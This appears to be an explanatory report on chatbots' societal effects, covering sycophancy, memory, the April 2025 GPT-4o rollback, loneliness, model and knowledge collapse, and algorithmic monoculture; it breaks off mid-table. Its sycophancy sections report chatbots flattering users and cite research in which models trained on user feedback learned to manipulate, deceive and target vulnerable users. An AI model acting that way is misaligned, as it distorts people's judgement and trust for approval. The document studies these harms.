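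Conversations with a chatbot can also do people good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot is better than other kinds of help.

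### From one conversation to the next

Many chatbots now have a memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes how a memory system extracts short notes from a conversation, later retrieves those that seem relevant, and adds them to the model's input. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests what happens when such a note affects an answer that should depend on other evidence. Someone who once complained that their sister was selfish might ask months later whether a family quarrel was their own fault, and get an answer that assumes she is selfish.

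Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with real users in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas with and without the students' chat histories. A memory profile, which summarises a user's history, made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 per cent more likely to give overly agreeable advice. The increase was 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The profiles didn't make Llama 4 Scout more agreeable, but the full conversations did.

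Some of this effect doesn't depend on knowing the user. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini also became more agreeable, by 15 and 9 per cent, after artificial conversations that no participant had taken part in. A long history of any kind may therefore make a model more likely to agree with the user. The difference between models also suggests that memory doesn't have to make a chatbot sycophantic, though a sample of 38 students is too small to show how memory affects the public.

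Users contribute to this loop through habit. People who get answers they like may return more often and ask more personal questions, which gives the chatbot more to store in its memory.

### Flattery and users' judgement

Cheng and colleagues ran experiments to test whether sycophancy changes what people think and whether they want more of it. They first gave 11 models, all released by 2025, about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models still took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average. On more general requests for advice, the models endorsed people's actions 48 per cent more often than human advisers did. The 48 per cent figure counts only answers that clearly took a side, 885 out of 3,027 for the typical model.

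The three experiments that followed had 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper with the same title).

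People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply, the effects were 1.5 to 3 times as large. Believing that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference to these effects.

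Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use the same adviser again. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. Users who mistake agreement for impartiality have no reason to seek another opinion.

Cheng and colleagues explain that the experiments had no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the live experiment, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and nobody knew who had really been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The researchers measured intentions straight after one exchange and did not check whether participants later apologised.

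### Ratings as a reward signal

If people prefer flattery, a company that trains on their ratings will tend to get a more flattering model. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) point out in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* that an interface also collects the data that shapes a system's later behaviour. A thumbs-up button, for example, records how the user felt about an answer at the time, but not what happened later, such as whether a business plan failed or a friendship ended.

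Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else properly. A small test could easily include no vulnerable users and so miss the behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

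Real ratings show the same pattern. For example, users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude. Companies usually take the reward signal from a *preference model* trained on people's choices, not from raw ratings, but this may not be enough protection. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. They add that some people may want to defer to a chatbot, in which case their ratings would reflect what they really want.

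### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a model trained partly on users' ratings and withdrew it within days. The company described the episode in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Both are unusually frank, but OpenAI had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake, and neither post includes a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model became.

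The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can combine badly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 4 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the candid answer 6 points ahead, so training still favours candour, but all three together put the flattering answer 2 points ahead, and training pushes the model towards flattery. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would see the margin shrink if they measured it, but would never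 see the model's preference reverse.

OpenAI also tested the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which measure mathematics, coding and general usefulness, among other things, mostly looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although the company's published principles for its models discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

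In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because the tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used to build the new reward signal. If flattery earns good ratings, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a test, even though its flattery should count against it.

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

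OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

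OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation. Personalisation could work against the other changes, given the effect of memory that Jain and colleagues measured in several models.

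The sycophancy caused by the update was unintended, but only partly unanticipated. Williams and Carroll had published their warning about training on user feedback five months earlier, and people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. They apparently didn't foresee that this particular combination of changes would cause it, but since they knew of the risk, they could have tested for it.

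### Two weeks without AI

Chatbots might also affect how much people see each other, and unlike flattery or delusion, this effect might not show in what a chatbot writes. Most people don't use chatbots for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for such an effect in ordinary users. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84 per cent of whom used it most often for productivity. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from other devices.

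Theory did not clearly predict the direction of the result. A chatbot that helps someone finish a report sooner might leave them more time for friends, but it might also replace the colleague who would have helped.

Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness follows a bell curve, this would make the average person in the fourteen-day group less lonely than about 54 per cent of the other group, instead of 50. The fourteen-day group also met people in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported. The average difference in time spent socialising could have been due to chance, but it grew significantly over the two weeks. Working time, mood and general well-being did not change measurably.

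Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues instead of consulting a chatbot. But only 7.7 per cent of the fourteen-day group's written answers mentioned turning to people instead, and 42 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives. Fewer distractions may explain some of the effect, since 9 per cent mentioned more free time or less time on their devices.

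This effect is unintended, since no feature of ChatGPT is designed to keep people apart. An examiner who read every answer would find nothing wrong with a good recipe, because the possible harm is that the user didn't phone someone to ask for it. Better answers could make the harm worse by giving users less reason to ask anyone else. But Zhao and colleagues cite research from 1998 on whether the internet was displacing social contact, so a designer could have thought of the possibility without knowing whether it would happen.

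The result needs to be replicated. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, three times the effect they found, and studies that only just detect a small effect tend to overestimate it. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who avoided AI for the full two weeks received a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for the single day. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, though a reanalysis that allowed for this gave similar results. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from giving it up, but those who used it more each day did not, which is odd if time with the chatbot displaces time with people.

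Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations among the roughly 70 per cent of participants who answered. The fourteen-day group also reported using AI less, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Either a lasting change in how people spend their time or the loss of so many participants could explain the remaining difference in loneliness.

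*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a review that lists short-term reductions in loneliness among the possible benefits of emotional use of chatbots, alongside harms such as addiction-like attachment. Both could happen if a chatbot comforts someone who is alone this evening but makes them less likely to call a friend over the following months.

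Like the experiments on people's feeds, this one changed AI use for only a few people. When someone asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague, the colleague loses a conversation too. But the participants' friends and colleagues could still use AI, so they had no new reason to ask the participants anything.

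## AI-written text as reading matter and training data

When someone asks ChatGPT a question instead of posting it on a public forum, nobody else can look up the answer later, and developers other than OpenAI can't collect it to train their models. Meanwhile, some of what chatbots write ends up on the web, where people read it and developers collect it as training data. This creates a slow feedback loop in which models add text to the web, people write less there themselves, and later models learn from the result.

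Nobody knows exactly how much of the web AI has written. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimated that AI wrote around half of all article-style pages, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026). The estimate excludes forums, shops and most other kinds of page, and it doesn't measure how many people read the articles. Such estimates also depend on software that guesses whether a person wrote a text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a detector would not flag an article whose author asked ChatGPT for the best films ever made and wrote up its list in their own words.

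AI-written pages can affect chatbots even without retraining, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. *RAG Collapse* reports simulations in which a model's answers narrowed when it retrieved pages it had written.

### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is a loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A normal distribution, or bell curve, is enough to show how it happens.

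1. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These stand for the human data.
2. Fit a new normal distribution to them. Its mean is the average of the 100 numbers, and its variance is their average squared distance from that average. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the data most probable.
3. Draw 100 new numbers from the fitted distribution, throw the old ones away, and fit again.

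The fitted variance is on average 1 per cent too small, because the 100 numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37 per cent of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰). Rare values decline the most. Numbers more than 2 from the centre make up 4.6 per cent of the original distribution, but only about 0.1 per cent of one with 37 per cent of its variance.

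Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays at 1, but the distribution still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original value. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while very large values in a few runs keep the average at 1. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with the correction, the variance tends to zero with probability one.

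In their *Nature* paper, they also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and so on. Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some text that it would never have produced. When each generation also got a random 10 per cent of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

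### Adding data instead of replacing them

In the bell-curve example, each generation's data replaces the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep the old data instead. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, error on stories like the originals rose with each generation. When they added the new stories to the old, the error stayed level or fell.

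They also proved a limit for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace the old, every generation adds as much error as the first, so the error after 100 generations is 100 times as large. If the data accumulate, generation *i* supplies 1/*i* of the total, and its noise adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first generation's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.645 times the original. If the dataset grows at the same rate but consists entirely of the latest model's output, each generation adds 1/*i* as much error as the first, and the total reaches 5.2 times the original after 100 generations and keeps rising.

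Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they mean different things by it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, from a catastrophic rise in error to the disappearance of rare material. They argue that accumulation is much closer to how companies train large models, since existing internet data remains available after each release and the leading developers already hold large collections of human text. They don't expect a catastrophic rise in error, but they expect models to lose some rare material and can't estimate how much. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers aren't independent. In one of that study's experiments, on pictures of faces, error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

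*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It assumes that the AI-written data contain a systematic error, which doesn't average out as the data grow. The model's error then can't fall below a floor that rises with the square of the AI-written share. This is compatible with the limit of 1.645, because a model may stop improving with more data but not get worse from one generation to the next.

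*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measured the loss of rare words directly, using a very simple model that learns which words follow each other in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The table gives the share of rare words still in the training text after 12 generations.

| Training text for each new generation | Rare words kept |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
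| The same, filtered to keep what a model of human text finds most likely | 2% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% |

Training in 2026 most resembles the case in the last row, but developers also filter their data, and a filter that favours typical text can remove the rare material they have kept. In a similar experiment with OPT-125m, keeping the half of the output to which the model assigned the highest probability preserved 5 per cent of rare words, compared with 57 per cent for a random half. Developers can choose better filters, but outsiders don't know which ones they use.

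Old text also can't supply new facts, so a model stays current only if people keep writing down what has changed. Le trained a series of models on statements about where 2,000 fictional people lived. Each model built on the one before, and 30 per cent of the text was fresh. The models named the right city for 65 per cent of people when nobody moved, but for only 28 per cent when 40 per cent of people moved between generations. In the second case, they gave a city where the person used to live for another 21 per cent.

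### Fewer questions in public

Programmers used to do much of this writing on Stack Overflow, a site where they post questions and others answer them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that in the six months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites this estimate and adds that the decline has continued. *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) reported that experts were leaving too. People also read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute, according to work by Lyu and colleagues cited in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026).

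How much new knowledge the public lost when questions fell by a quarter depends on which questions were missing. If the site had already answered most of them, the public lost little. If they concerned new software, the loss could be more than a quarter, because nobody had written the answers down before. Kallel and El Louadi add that the same reasoning may now take place in private chats and company wikis. In that case the knowledge still exists, but other people can't find it.

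### Two models of knowledge collapse

In *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, Peterson (2025) uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a narrowing of what people know when they rely on AI that favours the most typical ideas. Unlike a model, which can't choose its training data, people can deliberately look for rarer sources, but they may not go to the trouble.

Acemoglu and colleagues study this question with an economic model. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A person who works on a case learns about both, and the community pools the general knowledge. They assume that knowledge of a case is useless without general knowledge, and that nobody considers the benefit to others when deciding how hard to work. In the basic version, AI gives advice on cases but adds nothing to general knowledge.

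Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge, *e* the effort people make, *k* how much each unit of effort adds once the community has pooled it, and *s* how much the world changes between periods. Then

1/*X*(next period) = 1/(*X* + *ke*) + *s*.

Suppose *X* = 1, *ke* = 1 and *s* = 0.5 (invented figures). The right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the stock stays at 1. If good advice from AI leads people to halve their effort, *X* drops to 0.86 in the next period. If effort stayed at that level, *X* would settle at 0.78. But general knowledge makes effort worthwhile, so a smaller stock reduces effort again.

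Whether this decline stops depends on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1 per cent. The threshold in the model is 4, a very strong response in which halving the reward cuts effort to a sixteenth. If elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI shrinks the stock, but the stock settles above zero. If elasticity is above 4, sufficiently accurate AI drives the stock to zero from any starting point, while with less accurate AI the stock survives only if it was large enough to begin with. Professional standards, such as compulsory years of medical training, can make effort less elastic.

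Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity, which Kallel and El Louadi consider the main unknown. The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is also doubtful, since Acemoglu and colleagues mention in their introduction AI's role in designing new proteins. When they extend the model so that AI does produce general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge no longer falls to zero, but AI can still erode it if its contributions don't fully replace people's. The model is therefore better evidence that human knowledge could decline than that it will disappear.

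The model explains how users can each benefit while the group loses. For any given stock of knowledge, better advice helps the person who gets it, and one person's refusal would not noticeably raise the stock. Yet long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point, then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider deliberately limiting accuracy, which Kallel and El Louadi call politically infeasible. Both teams see a better case for improving how people share and pool what they learn, which raises welfare in the model at any level of AI accuracy.

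Le considers a simpler choice and reaches a milder result. Suppose a right answer is worth 1. People can find it themselves, which uses up 0.3 of that value and leaves them 0.7, or ask a model, which uses up none. At first, most of the model's training text comes from people who find answers themselves, so the model is accurate and asking gains people more. As more people ask, the training text fills with repeated answers, some of them out of date. The model's accuracy falls until asking is also worth 0.7, and people are no better off than before the model existed.

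That outcome depends on finding out being equally hard for everyone. When the effort required ranges evenly from 0 to 0.6, with the same average, the mean gain is 0.84 with the model and 0.70 without it, and most of the benefit goes to people for whom finding out is hardest. If checking an answer takes an effort of 0.05 and people look further only when it is wrong, the gain rises to 0.93, even when everyone's effort of finding out is the same. Le has not tested these results on real users, but they suggest that links to reliable sources could protect the shared stock as well as the people who follow them.

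### Do answers and writing become more alike?

The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (September 2026) drew attention to the risk of knowledge collapse. It is based on *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), which measures the variety of models' answers but doesn't test whether people's knowledge is shrinking. The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They compared the results with up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic.

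They measured variety as the exponential of entropy, which gives an effective number of different claims. Four equally common claims count as 4. If one claim makes up 70 per cent of the total and the other three 10 per cent each, the four count as about 2.6, because most answers make the same claim.

Google's pages scored 3,110 on average, making them 18.7 per cent more varied than the answers of GPT-5, the most varied model, which scored 2,621. The press release said GPT-5 was at least 18.7 per cent less varied than the search results, but the correct figure for that comparison is 15.7 per cent. Wright and colleagues also found that larger models were less varied than smaller ones, and that variety had risen over time in three of the four model families. Letting models search the web increased variety further, though that benefit could disappear if AI-written pages came to dominate the results.

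These scores don't distinguish true claims from false ones, so a model could raise its score by inventing things. They also don't describe what one person sees, since few people ask the same question in 200 ways or read 40 search results. The total variety still matters for a society, because different people can bring different information to a discussion. Answers about local topics reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language edition in five of the eight countries where the two could be compared, and they didn't reflect the local edition more in any of the eight.

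There is less evidence on people's own writing. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which essays written with ChatGPT were more alike. It was a small laboratory study of one kind of task, so it can't establish that writing in general is becoming more uniform. Kallel and El Louadi, however, cite a study by Noy and Zhang in which professionals wrote faster and better with an AI tool.

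Individuals can easily gain while the group loses variety. Suppose 100 students each have a different plot for a school play, and a chatbot offers them all the same plot, which is better than 80 of theirs. If those 80 students accept it, each has a better plot than before, but the school has 21 plots to choose from instead of 100. The best plot survives only if the student who thought of it recognises that it is better than the chatbot's.

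### What would show a decline

Developers face a similar conflict between their own interests and the shared stock of text. A company that sells a writing tool earns the revenue, but every company that trains on the web gets worse data if the tool fills it with repetitive pages. One company holding back would achieve little as long as its competitors carried on. In Le's model, if half of the training text comes directly from language models, twice as many people must find things out for themselves to keep the next language model equally accurate.

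A count from a single website cannot show that the shared stock is declining, because people may have moved their discussions elsewhere. Counting pages across the whole web cannot show it either, because an archive can grow while its quality falls. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) model the size and quality of shared archives separately. A more direct test would measure how long correct public answers take to appear for new problems, such as faults in newly released software. A delay that grew mainly in subjects where chatbots are widely used would be good evidence of a decline, provided private answers were not reaching other people any faster. Researchers could also test whether new models are less accurate about recent, obscure events than earlier models were about comparable events that were equally recent at the time.

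If people used the time AI saves them to solve harder problems and published the results, that would be evidence against a decline. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the mechanism behind knowledge collapse would fail if this happened systematically. Studies of customer-support staff and professional writers have found that AI speeds up their work, but they don't establish whether the time saved leads to anything other people can read.

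## Many people relying on the same system

A feedback loop takes time because people and models have to respond to each other, but a system with a large enough reach can affect a whole population on its first day, without learning anything. It can make the same mistake about the same person everywhere it is used, or send so many people in the same direction that they get in each other's way.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, it is one in ten. An auditor would find a 10 per cent error rate at every employer in both cases, and could detect the difference only by comparing which applicants each employer rejected.

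Even a little sharing makes it much more likely that every employer will reject the same good applicant. If the ten employers judge 99 per cent of applicants independently but share a single verdict on each of the rest, all ten will reject about one good applicant in 1,000. That is ten million times as many as with full independence, although each employer's error rate is still 10 per cent.

*Monoculture* means that many people or institutions rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. Buying AI models from different companies may not be enough to avoid monoculture.

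### People whom every system fails

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for cases that every available product got wrong. It compared three commercial systems on each of eleven standard datasets, for tasks such as recognising spoken commands or facial expressions. On one speech dataset, the three systems failed on 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 per cent. In all eleven datasets, joint failures were more common than they would have been if errors were independent.

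The systems' improvements were rarely on items that all three had got wrong. When one system got better from one year to the next, such items made up 27 per cent of its earlier errors but only about 10 per cent of the errors it corrected. One Amazon system corrected 303 errors in a year, none of them on a text that both rivals had misjudged.

Every system may fail on an item because it is hard, or appear to fail because the dataset labels it wrongly. But Toups and colleagues report that they had no difficulty labelling a sample of the failures themselves. People also share errors. On images of skin disease, dermatologists were either all right or all wrong more often than AI models were. But the models' answers coincided more on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists' answers showed no such difference.

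*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on real decisions. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games, covering 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics built many models, but they relied on largely the same games. The company also reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad performance could affect every application the person made through pymetrics during that time.

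The models rejected about 42 per cent of applications on average. If their decisions had been independent, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10 per cent were. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected from all ten. That is only about 21 people, but for every number of applications that Bommasani and colleagues examined, applicants were rejected from every position more often than chance would predict.

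The excess of shared rejections doesn't prove that the models were unfair. Competent employers would agree about unsuitable applicants without sharing any software, and Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. Shared rejections in that experiment were no more common than chance predicts. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. The comparison therefore can't show whether the excess came from one vendor's quirks or from weak applicants being recognized as weak.

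Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 of its models. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But to get their risk of being rejected everywhere below one in 1,000, applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

The same records show that pooling data can hide racial disparities. Under American guidelines, employers warrant scrutiny if they select one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate. When Bommasani and colleagues combined all positions, no racial group fell below that threshold. When they examined positions separately, Black applicants fell below it by a statistically significant margin in about 11 per cent of positions, which received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.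 An auditor therefore has to check each position separately for discrimination, and also follow the same people across positions to find those who are rejected repeatedly.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

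Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did accurate models from different developers. Accurate models may agree partly because they mostly fail on questions with a particularly plausible wrong answer, which would lead them to the same mistake even if they had nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer work has found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of them.

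Correlation limits how much anyone can gain from asking several models. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the error variance of their average, as a fraction of one forecast's, is

(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Averaging the forecasts of three such models leaves 85 per cent of a single model's variance, and adding more models can't reduce it below 77 per cent. For human forecasters, the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts leaves 47 per cent of one person's variance, and averaging a large crowd's leaves about 20 per cent.

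This comparison may exaggerate the models' shared faults. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 70 per cent chance, their errors will be identical whatever happens. Some of the correlation between the models' errors could therefore be due to good judgement. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

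A shared system can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

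In this example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. With invented factors of 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm 60 per cent. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

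| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does. But when both choose it, each gets 1.239, compared with 1.241 if they had used two recruiters. If the algorithm ranks the wrong person first, neither firm has a second opinion to correct it. The firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, even though an independent recruiter's first choice might have been better.

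The loss in this example is only 0.2 per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm's factor rises from 2.2 to 2.25. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also modest. In one, the loss is about 4 per cent, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extend the model to any number of firms and sources of advice in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. They prove that firms acting in their own interest still achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided, roughly, that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. This guarantee is weak, but it rules out the worst fears about monoculture within this model. It weakens further if the sources are biased enough to break the condition.

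### The case for sharing one system

Raghavan has since co-written the most thorough defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Its main argument is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms choose. If ten firms have one job each and twelve people apply, two will go without, whether the firms use one algorithm or ten. The calculation with ten employers and independent errors doesn't account for this, because it assumes each employer will hire everyone it approves.

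The argument works where places are limited and firms fill them all. It doesn't apply to someone whose voice no assistant can understand, since nobody else gains a place when the software fails. Even in hiring, it matters who is left without a job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can also exclude all members of a social group, and that whether shared or separate algorithms are riskier depends on how biased they are.

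Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants ranked highest by a randomly chosen language model. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had picked at random. But sharing a model can help some applicants. When the researchers gave each firm one job to fill, the people who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because anyone with one offer tended to have several. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Thirty applications made someone about twice as likely to find work as one application did, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

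A shared system can also combine information from many sources. If ten firms make independent estimates of each candidate, the average has a tenth of the error variance of a single estimate. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms that all used such an average hired better people than firms using their separate estimates, and firms sharing a single ordinary estimate did worst. The gain depends on someone still making the ten independent estimates. A vendor that replaces ten recruiters with one model doesn't pool their knowledge, and averaging the estimates of ten similar language models would help much less.

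Errors are easier to correct when people rely on one system, because investigators can trace a pattern of rejections to a single ranking and a repair reaches everyone. By contrast, Toups and colleagues found that improving one of several systems rarely helped people whom every system had failed. But a bad change to a shared system also reaches everyone, as it did when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

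A system that always picks what looks best may reject a good option after some early bad luck, and if everyone uses that system, nobody will try the option again. Hedden and Raghavan take this objection more seriously than the others. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely than one group with shared information to find out which of two options is better. A shared system can avoid this problem by sometimes trying options that look worse, as many large platforms already do.

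### A short cut that too many people take

Crowding is a different problem, because it can happen even when the system makes no mistakes. Suppose one road into a city always takes 60 minutes. A second road, known only to people with a certain app, takes 60*s* minutes, where *s* is the share of all drivers who use it. Each user saves 60(1 − *s*) minutes. The average saving across all drivers, including those without the app, is 60*s*(1 − *s*) minutes.

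| Share of drivers using the app | Minutes saved per user | Minutes saved per driver overall |
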